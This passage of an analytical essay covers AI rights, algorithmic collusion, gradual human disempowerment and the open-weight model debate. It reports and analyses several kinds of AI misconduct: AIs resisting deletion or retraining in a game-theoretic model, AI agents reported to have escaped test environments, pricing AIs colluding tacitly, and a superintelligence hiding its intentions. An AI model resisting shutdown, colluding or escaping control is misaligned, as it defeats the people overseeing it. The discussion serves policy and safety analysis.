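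Rivals can hold each other to account only if they know who did what. Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, complained that nearly everyone imagines AI in one of three forms: as a corporate slave, as a blob that spreads everywhere, or as a single all-powerful system. He compared these to feudalism, chaos and despotism respectively. He wanted AIs to be separate individuals of roughly equal strength. Each would keep a "Soul Kernel", a kind of identity card, in a specific piece of hardware, even if it did most of its work elsewhere. Customers and other AIs could check the kernel and refuse to deal with any AI without one. A weaker AI would need a stronger one to vouch for it.

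The refusal to deal is the best part of the plan, because it can spread faster than a parliament can pass laws. But an AI is harder to identify than a company. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that AIs can copy themselves, split and merge, and that what looks like a single agent is often already several instances running on different models. If an AI loses its kernel for fraud, a copy with the same habits could register the next day. A penalty would have to reach every copy, or the people who profit from them.

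Brin's plan also requires AIs of similar strength, so it would not work against an AI with a decisive lead. He was not sure the plan would work, but he was sure nothing else could. In *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, Brin (2026) still called this sort of rivalry the only method that had ever tamed human predators.

### Making peace pay

A capable AI would still need a reason to follow the law rather than fight. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to try to supply one. They consider AIs that are roughly as capable as people, can plan ahead, and have goals that partly conflict with their owners'. Under today's law, such an AI is property. Its owner has good reason to delete or retrain it to get an AI that better serves the owner's goals, and the police would take the owner's side. The AI therefore has good reason to resist. Threatening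 it with further punishment would achieve little, because it already expects to lose everything.

Salib and Goldstein use "attack" to mean any attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, including shutting an AI down. The table shows their model's payoffs, which they chose only to illustrate the incentives.

| What the two sides do | No rights for AIs | AIs can make contracts, and trade lasts |
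|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each |

Without rights, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side holds back, attacking gets 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the other side attacks, attacking gets 1,000 instead of nothing. So both attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000 by holding back.

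A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attack might leave no courts to enforce it. A simple right not to be deleted is also weak, because people would lose something by honouring it, so an AI could expect them to withdraw it later. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI might, for example, invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked, and a court can enforce a deal of that size. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, and both can go on trading.

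Trade between people seems to reduce conflict somewhat. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the European powers that went to war in 1914 had been trading heavily with one another.

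The model also depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the preference for a gain now over the same gain later, and write that including it would generally just mean that more deals are needed. But if each deal is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 (3 divided by 0.001), and attacking is still the better choice. Trade is worth more than the 5,000 from attacking only if the value falls by less than 0.06 per cent per deal, or about 20 per cent a year at one deal a day. An AI that expects its maker to replace it within months would have little reason to wait for the benefits of trade. Contract rights would therefore have to come with a credible prospect of a long future.

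Fear can also ruin the peace, because even with contracts, a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the other side will hold back is more than one in two. If trade is worth 10,000, a chance of just over one in six is enough. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge the problem, and hope that passing a law to give AIs these rights would itself show that people meant to cooperate.

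Letting AIs own property would be risky for people, because an AI could save up and buy weapons. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any general right to privacy, to reproduce or to improve themselves, and would stop recognising an AI's contracts if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving AIs inalienable ownership of their own parameters and the computers they need. It also predicts, as Hanson does, that AIs will value the law partly because it protects them from each other.

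Critics worry that such rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts often balance one right against another, and that the state may override a right if it follows a fair procedure. This answer is good enough when a company accuses an AI of fraud, but an AI that was copying itself across the internet would keep spreading before a hearing could be held. Emergency powers could let people switch it off first, though an AI would then have to trust people not to declare emergencies whenever it suited them.

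### When people have little to sell

The peace Salib and Goldstein describe lasts only while people have something AIs want. They think comparative advantage could make it last a long time. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of paid work, so she pays a slower accountant $300. In the same way, an AI whose only goal was to discover prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers, even though it could do the job better, because the job would take computing power it could use to find primes.

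This works if the AI is short of something people don't need, such as specialised chips. If it is short of energy, it would do better to take the power stations. Salib and Goldstein write that it would "let humans starve in the dark".

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. If an AI could maintain a server with $2 worth of computing time, nobody would pay a person more than $2 to do it, whatever food costs. That wage might rise if AIs found better uses for computing time and made it more valuable, but it might also fall if they learned to do the job with less of it.

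People would start out owning nearly all the land, energy and computers, and could sell these to AIs, but only until the AIs had bought what they wanted. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights are useless, and "we are dead either way", if an AI could easily defeat humanity and has no use for human labour.

### Collusion without a word

Hanson's and Brin's arguments both depend on AIs restraining one another. AIs might instead learn that they benefit from leaving one another alone. Economists have found similar behaviour in simple pricing programs, which can learn not to undercut one another.

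In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had two programs sell similar products in a simulated market. In each round, each program chose one of 15 prices and then observed its profit and what both had charged. The programs learned by trial and error. They could not exchange messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate. The researchers measured collusion as

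(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

This measure is 0 under full competition and 1 if the sellers earn as much as a monopoly would. The two programs usually ended up between 0.7 and 0.9. With three sellers the average was 0.64, and with four it was 0.56.

To see what was keeping prices high, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other. The other program cut its own price in the next round, so the gain from undercutting was brief and a price war followed. Over several more rounds, both prices climbed back to near their earlier level.

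The programs needed an average of about 850,000 rounds to learn this, which is too slow for most real markets. Language models can start with a general understanding of business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They told the agents to pursue long-run profit and did not mention collusion, but prices still settled above the competitive level. Profits came close to a monopoly's with one version of the instructions. Prices were lower, but still above that level, when the instructions reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

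Real markets provide some evidence too. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two German petrol stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software.

Brin would pay informers, much as governments break up cartels by offering leniency to the first member that confesses. But it is hard to inform on a cartel whose members have never communicated, and the programs in Calvano's market left no evidence except their prices. Adding sellers weakened the collusion but did not end it, which suggests that Brin would need many independent AIs. Collusion could also do more harm than raising prices. If AIs that report fraud get reported in return, they might learn to tolerate each other's fraud in the same way.

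Enforcing the law on AIs also requires keeping track of them. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other systems.

### What happens when nobody needs people

People had bargaining power long before they had enforceable rights, because rulers and employers needed their work and obedience. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose this power even if no AI ever rebelled and nobody planned it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

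1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because almost nothing gets done without people.
2. AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in one role after another. Under competitive pressure, companies and governments that keep people in these roles fall behind those that don't.
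3. As wages shrink relative to the rest of the economy, people have less influence as customers. American consumers now account for about 70 per cent of the country's spending, and they can do so mainly because workers receive about 60 per cent of its income.
4. Governments have less reason to please citizens whose taxes and labour they no longer need.
5. Each loss makes the others worse. AI companies, for example, can use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, and then grow faster under friendlier laws.
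6. In the end people can no longer direct enough of the world's resources to reverse the process, and perhaps not enough to stay alive.

The claim about governments is the most important one for an open society. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states educated their people and gave them political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. Soldiers and police may also refuse to use force against their neighbours, and automated forces would remove that possibility. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German forces assembled against them did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

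People might not notice that they were losing bargaining power while they were getting richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers earn 60 of them. AI then multiplies output by ten while wages stay the same. Nobody is poorer, but wages have fallen from 60 to 6 per cent of income. A government that taxes all income at the same rate now gets 94 per cent of its revenue from sources other than wages. A general strike that would once have bankrupted it within months would now do it little financial harm.

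Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the machines and paying everybody an income would shift the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would depend on government payments while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. They also consider limits on what AI may own or decide, but expect these to help only temporarily, because a country that gives up some of AI's benefits may fall behind countries that don't. They recommend measuring the problem, for instance by tracking how many major business decisions AI makes, but admit that nobody has a plausible plan for solving it.

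*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may not hold, because millions of people who had lost their jobs would still have votes, at least for a while, and could use them to slow the change or demand a share of the profits. But they would have to act while governments still needed them, and at that point the economy may be booming and the warnings may sound exaggerated.

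### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money from oil or similar sources and need little work from their citizens. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues write that people who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and powerful families loyal. Saudi citizens pay no income tax and cannot vote out their king. Many live comfortably, which suggests that a government can treat people well for a long time without needing them, but they have no reliable remedy if it stops.

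The usual counterexample is Norway, which was a stable democracy long before it found large oil reserves in 1969 and has remained one. Researchers also disagree about how much oil harms democracy elsewhere. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. If strong institutions can survive oil, they might also survive AI.

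Even an oil state needs workers. In the autumn of 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike, and production fell from about six million barrels a day to well under two million. The Shah fled the following January. If AI had run the oil wells and the army, the workers would have had nothing to withhold. The threat AI poses to human bargaining power may therefore be greater than the experience of oil states suggests.

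It also shows that people can be needed and still have little power. The Gulf states depend heavily on migrant workers, who have little influence because their employers can send them home and hire others. Slaves also had little power, though their owners needed them. Work gives people power when they can refuse it together and are hard to replace.

Pensioners have mostly stopped working, yet democracies tend to treat them well because they vote in large numbers. So elections can protect people whom the economy doesn't need, as long as officials and soldiers respect the results. Today those officials and soldiers are humans who have parents and expect to grow old, so they have a personal stake in how pensioners are treated.

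### Laine's technologies of freedom

In *The technology of liberalism*, Rudolf Laine traces this kind of bargaining power through the history of weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small armed elite could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful, and rulers who wanted large armies needed ordinary people to fight in them. Armoured knights concentrated power again, until cheap firearms made mass armies useful. Western democracies developed while states needed both mass armies and skilled workers. Advanced AI could end both needs within a few years.

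Laine distinguishes technologies that give people more power over the world from technologies that protect each person's own sphere of freedom. If AI supplies enormous power, protection will be scarcer, so Laine wants engineers to work on that. Laine's favourite example is encryption, because a message that takes almost no time to encrypt could take a supercomputer hundreds of years to break. Other examples are home batteries, protection from airborne disease, and AI that people can use privately. Buterin's d/acc includes many of the same technologies.

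Laine also wants people to keep something to bargain with. The people who do a job now have much of the knowledge that companies need to automate it. If workers kept control of that knowledge, they could use it to train many small, specialised AIs of their own, and a few big developers would have less power. Hayek's shipper could then earn a living from an AI trained on his knowledge of which steamers are sailing half empty. But this works only if the big developers don't collect the knowledge first, and a worker may be able to sell it only once.

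Laine acknowledges a tension in this programme. Batteries and 3D printers make people less dependent on others, but mutual dependence gives powerful people a reason to behave. A household that needs nothing from the government is harder to starve, but it may also have nothing it can withhold from the government in protest. Encryption has limits too, since it can hide a message from the police but cannot stop them from arresting its author.

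### Ownership and personal AIs

People who can't live on wages could live on the profits of AI, much as Hanson's pensioners live on their savings. A government could give every citizen shares in AI companies or in a national fund. Norway, for example, already has a public fund worth roughly $350,000 per inhabitant, although the state owns it and citizens can't withdraw a share.

Ownership would preserve some bargaining power, as well as income, only if people received it before their labour lost its value and the government could not easily take it back. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's highest court later ruled that residents had no automatic right to it. In 2018 voters elected a governor who had promised full dividends. But the dividend itself gave residents no way to stop the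 cut, and people without votes would have had to accept it.

Shares that carry votes would be better than a payment, because shareholders can replace a company's managers. But people would have to use those votes, and many would sell their shares when they needed money. A government could forbid them to sell, but if AIs made nearly all of a company's decisions, shareholders might still be able to do little more than approve those decisions without understanding them.

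Personal AIs could help with that. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests as fast as AI-run institutions act. Verdon similarly hopes to give everyone a powerful AI of their own. A delegate could read a thousand-page bill overnight, find the clause that harms its user, and organise a boycott with a million other delegates. It would have to serve its user rather than the company that made it, so the user would need to control the model and its hardware, or be able to check how the company runs it. It would also have to be capable enough that a bank's or a ministry's AI could not easily outwit it, which is difficult if the bank can afford a thousand times as much computing power.

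But a delegate can't create bargaining power. Even a skilled negotiator can't win a strike for workers whose employer doesn't need them. Delegates would be most useful while people still had votes, property and jobs to defend, which is a good reason to develop them early.

### Enhancing people

Many transhumanists think people will lose their bargaining power only if they stay as they are. Ray Kurzweil, for example, has long expected people to merge with AI, much as More hoped in his reply to Joy. If people could think as quickly and learn as much as machines, employers would still want to hire them and governments would still need their cooperation.

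This would work only if human enhancement kept up with AI. Selecting embryos for intelligence would take about twenty years to produce the first adults, whereas AI developers release better models every few months. Brain implants could arrive sooner, but so far they have mostly helped people with paralysis or other disabilities.

A brain implant that delivers more data might not make its owner decide much faster, because the brain itself may be the slow part. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people take in about a billion bits of information a second through their senses but think and act at only about 10 bits a second, whether they are typing, speaking or playing video games.

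Merging with machines could get around this limit by letting the machine do most of the thinking. But if the machine does nearly everything, the human adds little, and an employer could save money by using the machine alone. People whose minds ran entirely on computers would have no slow brain to hold them back. But nobody knows how to copy a mind onto a computer, and anyone who could be copied would have to compete with their copies for work. Enhancement would also have to be cheap enough for almost everyone. Otherwise, enhanced people could form an elite that needed everyone else no more than the machines did.

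But even modest enhancement might strengthen the law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* argues that people are safer when nobody can draw a clear line between those who hold power and those who don't. People with some AI in their bodies could help blur that line even if they couldn't match the best machines. There would have to be a great many of them, and they would have to vary enough that a coalition planning to rob the humans could not agree on who counted as human.

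## Releasing AI models for anyone to download

Giving people an open-weight model is the surest way to provide a personal AI that its maker can't alter or switch off. A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine its answers. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online, where anyone can download, run and modify them. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on their own computers, and customers send in questions over the internet.

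"Open source" is a stricter term. In *Open Language Models* (2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses it for models whose developers also publish the training data and code, so that others can repeat the training. Few developers do this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the account of its training data that the usual definition of open source requires. People who download these models can use and adapt them, but can't easily train a successor.

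Releasing a powerful AI model for anyone to download is probably the most direct test of the open-society ideal among current policies. The developer gives up control of the model and trusts that free people will do more good with it than a few criminals will do harm.

### A release that nobody can take back

Some uses of AI would hardly exist without open models. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers without a signal can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone.

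Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists more general benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A hospital could run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone. It could also rely on the model for years, because the developer can't change or retire it. Some safety research requires access to the weights. Scott Alexander thinks that if AI becomes central to life, open weights might determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

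But the developer gives up most of its means of preventing misuse. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for dangerous requests, ban users, fix weak safeguards and withdraw the model. Once a model has been released, the developer can do none of this, because copies are already on private machines. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people who have the weights can remove that training. Some models may not have been trained to refuse at all. GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model from the summer of 2026, refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

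Trial and error is harder with downloadable models because developers can't recall them. When Comet airliners broke up in flight, the airline could stop flying them, but if people discover a terrible use for a released model, its developer can only decline to release the next one.

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, because it worried that the model would help people mass-produce fake news. It published a small version in February and larger ones over the next nine months, and looked for misuse in between. It found no strong evidence of any, and released the full model in November. GPT-2 now looks harmless, and the episode made many researchers suspicious of later warnings. Still, the method was sensible, because OpenAI could have stopped at any stage. Staged release works less well when the largest version can do something that the smaller ones can't.

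### The founding of OpenAI

OpenAI was founded on an argument for openness. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). They launched OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. In its announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code. It wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills", and as widely and evenly distributed as possible. The next day, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted this passage with the words "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

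The journalist Steven Levy asked whether making AI openly available would help a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and together can contain those who aren't. In the same way, he thought, "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He thought a single AI far more powerful than anything else would be much more dangerous, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

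Altman's argument resembles Madison's, with AIs in place of ambitious politicians. It is most convincing for harms that other people can see and reverse, such as fraud or propaganda. A thousand well-meaning biologists with good AI can't necessarily stop one person from releasing a germ, though they may be able to limit the outbreak.

Alexander replied six days after the announcement in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He thought Altman and Musk were worrying about the wrong kind of developer. He imagined a Dr. Good, who understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test it for as long as necessary, and a Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. With equal resources, Dr. Amoral would win, because skipping the tests saves years. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and offset that advantage. But if Dr.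 Good publishes each discovery, Dr. Amoral can download it and run the resulting AI while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless developer sets the pace for everyone.

Alexander granted that openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, since it would stop any one party from exploiting a monopoly on the technology. But he feared a "hard takeoff", the kind of sudden jump that Yudkowsky expected. Everybody would then have a useful AI only briefly, and perhaps nobody would control the AIs that came next.

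Alexander was too relaxed about concentrated power. He expected the American government to break up or regulate any company that grew dangerously strong. But officials might want the power for themselves, and in a slow takeoff they would have years to acquire it. Alexander more or less argued that even a bad ruler is better than extinction, but the choice also depends on how likely each outcome is, and his essay gives no probabilities.

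Someone emailed Musk a link to the essay, and on 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, about its argument. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said "open" meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". The longer text on Simon Willison's Weblog shows that Sutskever still favoured sharing everything in the short term, to help with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup".

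Within three weeks of the announcement, two of OpenAI's leaders had privately accepted that its openness would have to end. OpenAI (2024) made the exchange public after Musk sued the company. He complained in the suit that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024).

### Bostrom on what openness does to a race

Bostrom gave the question its first long academic treatment in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), which the journal Global Policy accepted in 2017. He pointed out that a developer can publish its safety methods, its goals or what its systems can do while keeping its code private. He thought openness about safety methods and goals was probably good in the short and long run. He worried about openness in science and code because it narrows the gap between competitors near the end of a race to develop AI.

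Suppose, as Bostrom did, that making an AI safe takes six months of extra work after everything else is finished. A developer with a ten-month lead can do the work and still finish four months ahead. If it has published so much that its lead is only two months, it will finish four months behind someone who skips the work. A narrow lead would also discourage developers from using any safeguard that makes an AI slower.

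He used a simple model to illustrate how secrecy favours large groups. Suppose building an AI takes three key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one in a given period. Ten researchers who share their results have a 65 per cent chance of finding each idea (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

| Ideas still to find | Lone researcher succeeds | Team of ten succeeds | Team's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
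| Three, if everyone works in secret | 0.1% | 28% | 276 times |
| One, if the other two are public | 10% | 65% | 6.5 times |

OpenAI's founders would have liked the second row, because a giant like Google has a much smaller advantage there. But many more people can take the last step, and some of them will be careless. The model also assumes that ideas are the scarce resource. If everyone has the ideas and computing power is scarce, whoever can afford the most chips will probably win, and openness will help rich companies and governments more than the man in the garage.

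Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check. If different groups build their AIs from the same published code, the AIs may all have the same flaw. Competition among the strong also doesn't necessarily protect the weak. Modern humans competed with each other for tens of thousands of years, but this did little to protect the other human species, which died out.

On the other hand, he thought outsiders might help more with safety than with performance, because a company soon finds out if its AI is less capable than it hoped but can deceive itself about safety for much longer. He also thought companies would have less reason to rush if they trusted each other to share the benefits, which is the same as lowering enmity in the race model. He tentatively concluded that a closer race was a serious drawback for anyone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival.

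### The case against a trusted few

Ben Goertzel defended open development before OpenAI existed. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Goertzel and Pitt had "a strong skepticism about self-appointed elite groups" that claim to know what is best for everyone. They warned that even if the members were saints, somebody might corrupt the leaders or seize the laboratory by force, or a member might defect. Goertzel and Pitt also hoped that many outside programmers would find faults that a small team missed.

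Goertzel and Pitt knew that a terrorist group could turn their code into something destructive. They observed that dangerous knowledge was already public and that terrorists seldom used it, apparently because few people who join such groups can turn published science into working machines. They admitted that nobody could measure how much protection this lack of skill gave, and said that neither approach was a panacea.

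Two of these arguments apply less well to today's open-weight models than to the software Goertzel was writing. A programmer can find errors by reading code, but nobody can find a model's flaws by reading its billions of numbers, although researchers can run experiments on them. A textbook is useless to a terrorist who can't follow it, but a good model can explain it, answer questions and do some of the work. The argument for distrusting elites holds up better today. Sutskever's email shows how easily a small group can change its mind about a public promise without telling the public.

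In 2023 several AI companies and researchers proposed that governments license the most capable models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, objected in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that strict licensing and surveillance would probably fail, would concentrate power unsustainably and might undo some of the gains of the Enlightenment. He wanted to balance "defending society and empowering society to defend itself". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from the people who control it.

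Howard's argument is strongest when a licence would decide who may use a general tool. For example, a government that can read everyone's messages with AI is more dangerous if citizens have no comparable AI. The argument is weaker where control over a germ or a power station helps an attacker more than a defender. It may therefore support releasing most models freely and debating whether to release the few with unusually dangerous abilities.

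The computing power that AI needs has also changed the debate. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would require computing on a large scale. If only large organisations have that much, a careless individual can't just download the plans and switch the AI on. Alexander has come to accept something similar. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten, he explains that he had imagined AI as an algorithm that could leak, letting anyone who had it become a leading developer. Today people can use a downloaded model but can't easily improve on it.

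His old worry may return in another form. If algorithms matter as much as Kaplan reported, publishing them would bring rivals much closer, even if publishing one model's weights would not. And once a downloaded model can do AI research, there is less difference between using it and improving it, because people can use the model to work on its own improvement.

### How much harm one release adds

Defenders of open models often object that critics blame the models for dangers that exist anyway. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, which is how much it adds to the harm people can already do. An analyst would identify a specific threat, assess how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work, and then look for evidence that the release increases the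 danger. The analyst would also consider how easily people could defend against the added danger. For most kinds of misuse, Kapoor and his colleagues found the existing studies too incomplete to determine the marginal risk.

How much risk a new open model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose 100,000 people have the skills to attempt a biological attack, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, so there is one attempt per decade on average. With only the internet, an attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success. The open models already available raise this to 5 per cent, and a new one would raise it to 6 per cent. The table shows how much the new model adds to the chance of a successful attack within ten years.

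| What the analyst compares the new model with | Added risk over ten years |
|---|---|
| The internet alone | 3.8 percentage points |
| The open models already available | 0.9 points |
| The same, if a rival will release an equally capable model in six months anyway | 0.05 points |

The same release looks about eighty times as dangerous in the first row as in the last. The first comparison is unfair when deciding about one model, because it counts harm that earlier models have already made possible. The last is fair if the rival really will go ahead. But if the rival is waiting to see what everyone else does, each developer can use the other to justify its own release, and the danger grows as it did in Alexander's lake.

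Small increases in risk also accumulate. A rule might permit any release that raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than a tenth, compared with the models already available. Since each release would then count among the available models, ten in a row could pass and together multiply the chance by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰). A government would need to limit the total increase as well as test each release.

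Defenders get the new model too. If they used it to cut every attacker's chance of success by a fifth, the 6 per cent in the example would fall to 4.8 per cent, slightly lower than before the release. Howard hoped for this effect, and the calculation has to include it, but only if it is real. A model that could help scientists design a vaccine doesn't lower anyone's risk until the vaccine has been made.

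OpenAI ran a version of the test before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. It tried to make the model as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, since others might do the same. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. Compared with other open models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology. Testing an altered model is much more informative than counting how often the original refuses. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and developers with less money or less interest in safety may not run such tests.

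### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can try to stop a model from giving out dangerous information by leaving that information out of its training data. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of some of them. The filtered models did much worse than the others on tests of that subject and about as well on unrelated tasks. They also withstood long attempts to teach them the missing material far better than models with safeguards added after training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

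This is the most promising research on safer releases, because the protection doesn't depend on the user's cooperation. But it has a large gap, because the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers included it with a question. Someone who had the right documents or connected the model to a search engine would get around part of the protection. A much more capable model might also use the biology it did know to work out some of what was missing.

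Filtering dangerous material out of training data suits biology better than hacking. Few programmers or doctors need a model that can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but a model that finds and repairs security flaws has to be trained on how attackers could use them. Removing that material would weaken defenders as well as attackers. Filtering also can't change models that people have already downloaded, or stop developers from releasing unfiltered ones.

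### How far behind open models are

The best models have generally been closed, which gives the world some time before anyone can download equally capable ones. Estimates of this delay vary. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how long open models took to match earlier leading scores. By this measure, on 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and the American model Ergo, from Amazon, was 177.

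Open models may be further behind than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, put them 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can train on public tests, deliberately or not. None of these figures include the closed developers' unreleased models.

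The lag in hacking ability matters more for safety. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Dario Amodei estimated China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks after that estimate, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Lambert, writing on Interconnects, thought the model had cut the overall gap to perhaps three to five months, from the six to nine that people had been debating.

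In AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as models released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI found that a long run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Alexander Barry of Epoch AI, reached a similar figure for the lag in October for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. The lower end of Amodei's estimate for hacking was therefore about right, even though Kimi K3 had narrowed the gap in general ability.

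A lag of a few months can be a large or a small difference in ability, depending on how fast models improve. If ability doubles every D months and open models are L months behind, closed models are ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

Mozilla estimated that open models lagged 4.4 months behind closed ones, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. Closed models were doubling that length every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could. If the doubling time fell to two months and the lag stayed the same, closed models could handle tasks 4.6 times as long. People who relied on open models would then be much weaker relative to the leading companies, but defenders would have no more time than before to prepare for each ability's open release.

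### The policy dispute of 2026

In 2026, the arguments of 2015 became a dispute about law, once the best open models could help with hacking and most of them came from China. Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* discusses an open letter supporting open weights that more than a hundred companies signed. The signatories included Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, although OpenAI by then kept the weights of its best models to itself. Some of these companies have commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia, for instance, sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model.

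Anthropic did not sign, but it said it supported open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Alexander calls this ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and Anthropic did not say what should happen then. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban during the summer and decided against it.

Alexander is neutral on banning open models, though he worries about AI. He doesn't think open release can last, but he sees no need to fight it in advance. Closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, so if a dangerous ability appears, the companies will have six months to warn people. He expects misuse to start small, with criminals using open models to steal or destroy billions of dollars' worth of data. He predicts that the public will then panic and governments will act long before civilisation is in danger.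 He makes the same argument about biological attacks, which have usually killed nobody. AI would make them twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, and he thinks two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax letter would be enough to lead to a ban. Campaigning for a ban now would use up influence that people may need for dangers that come without warning, such as a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions.

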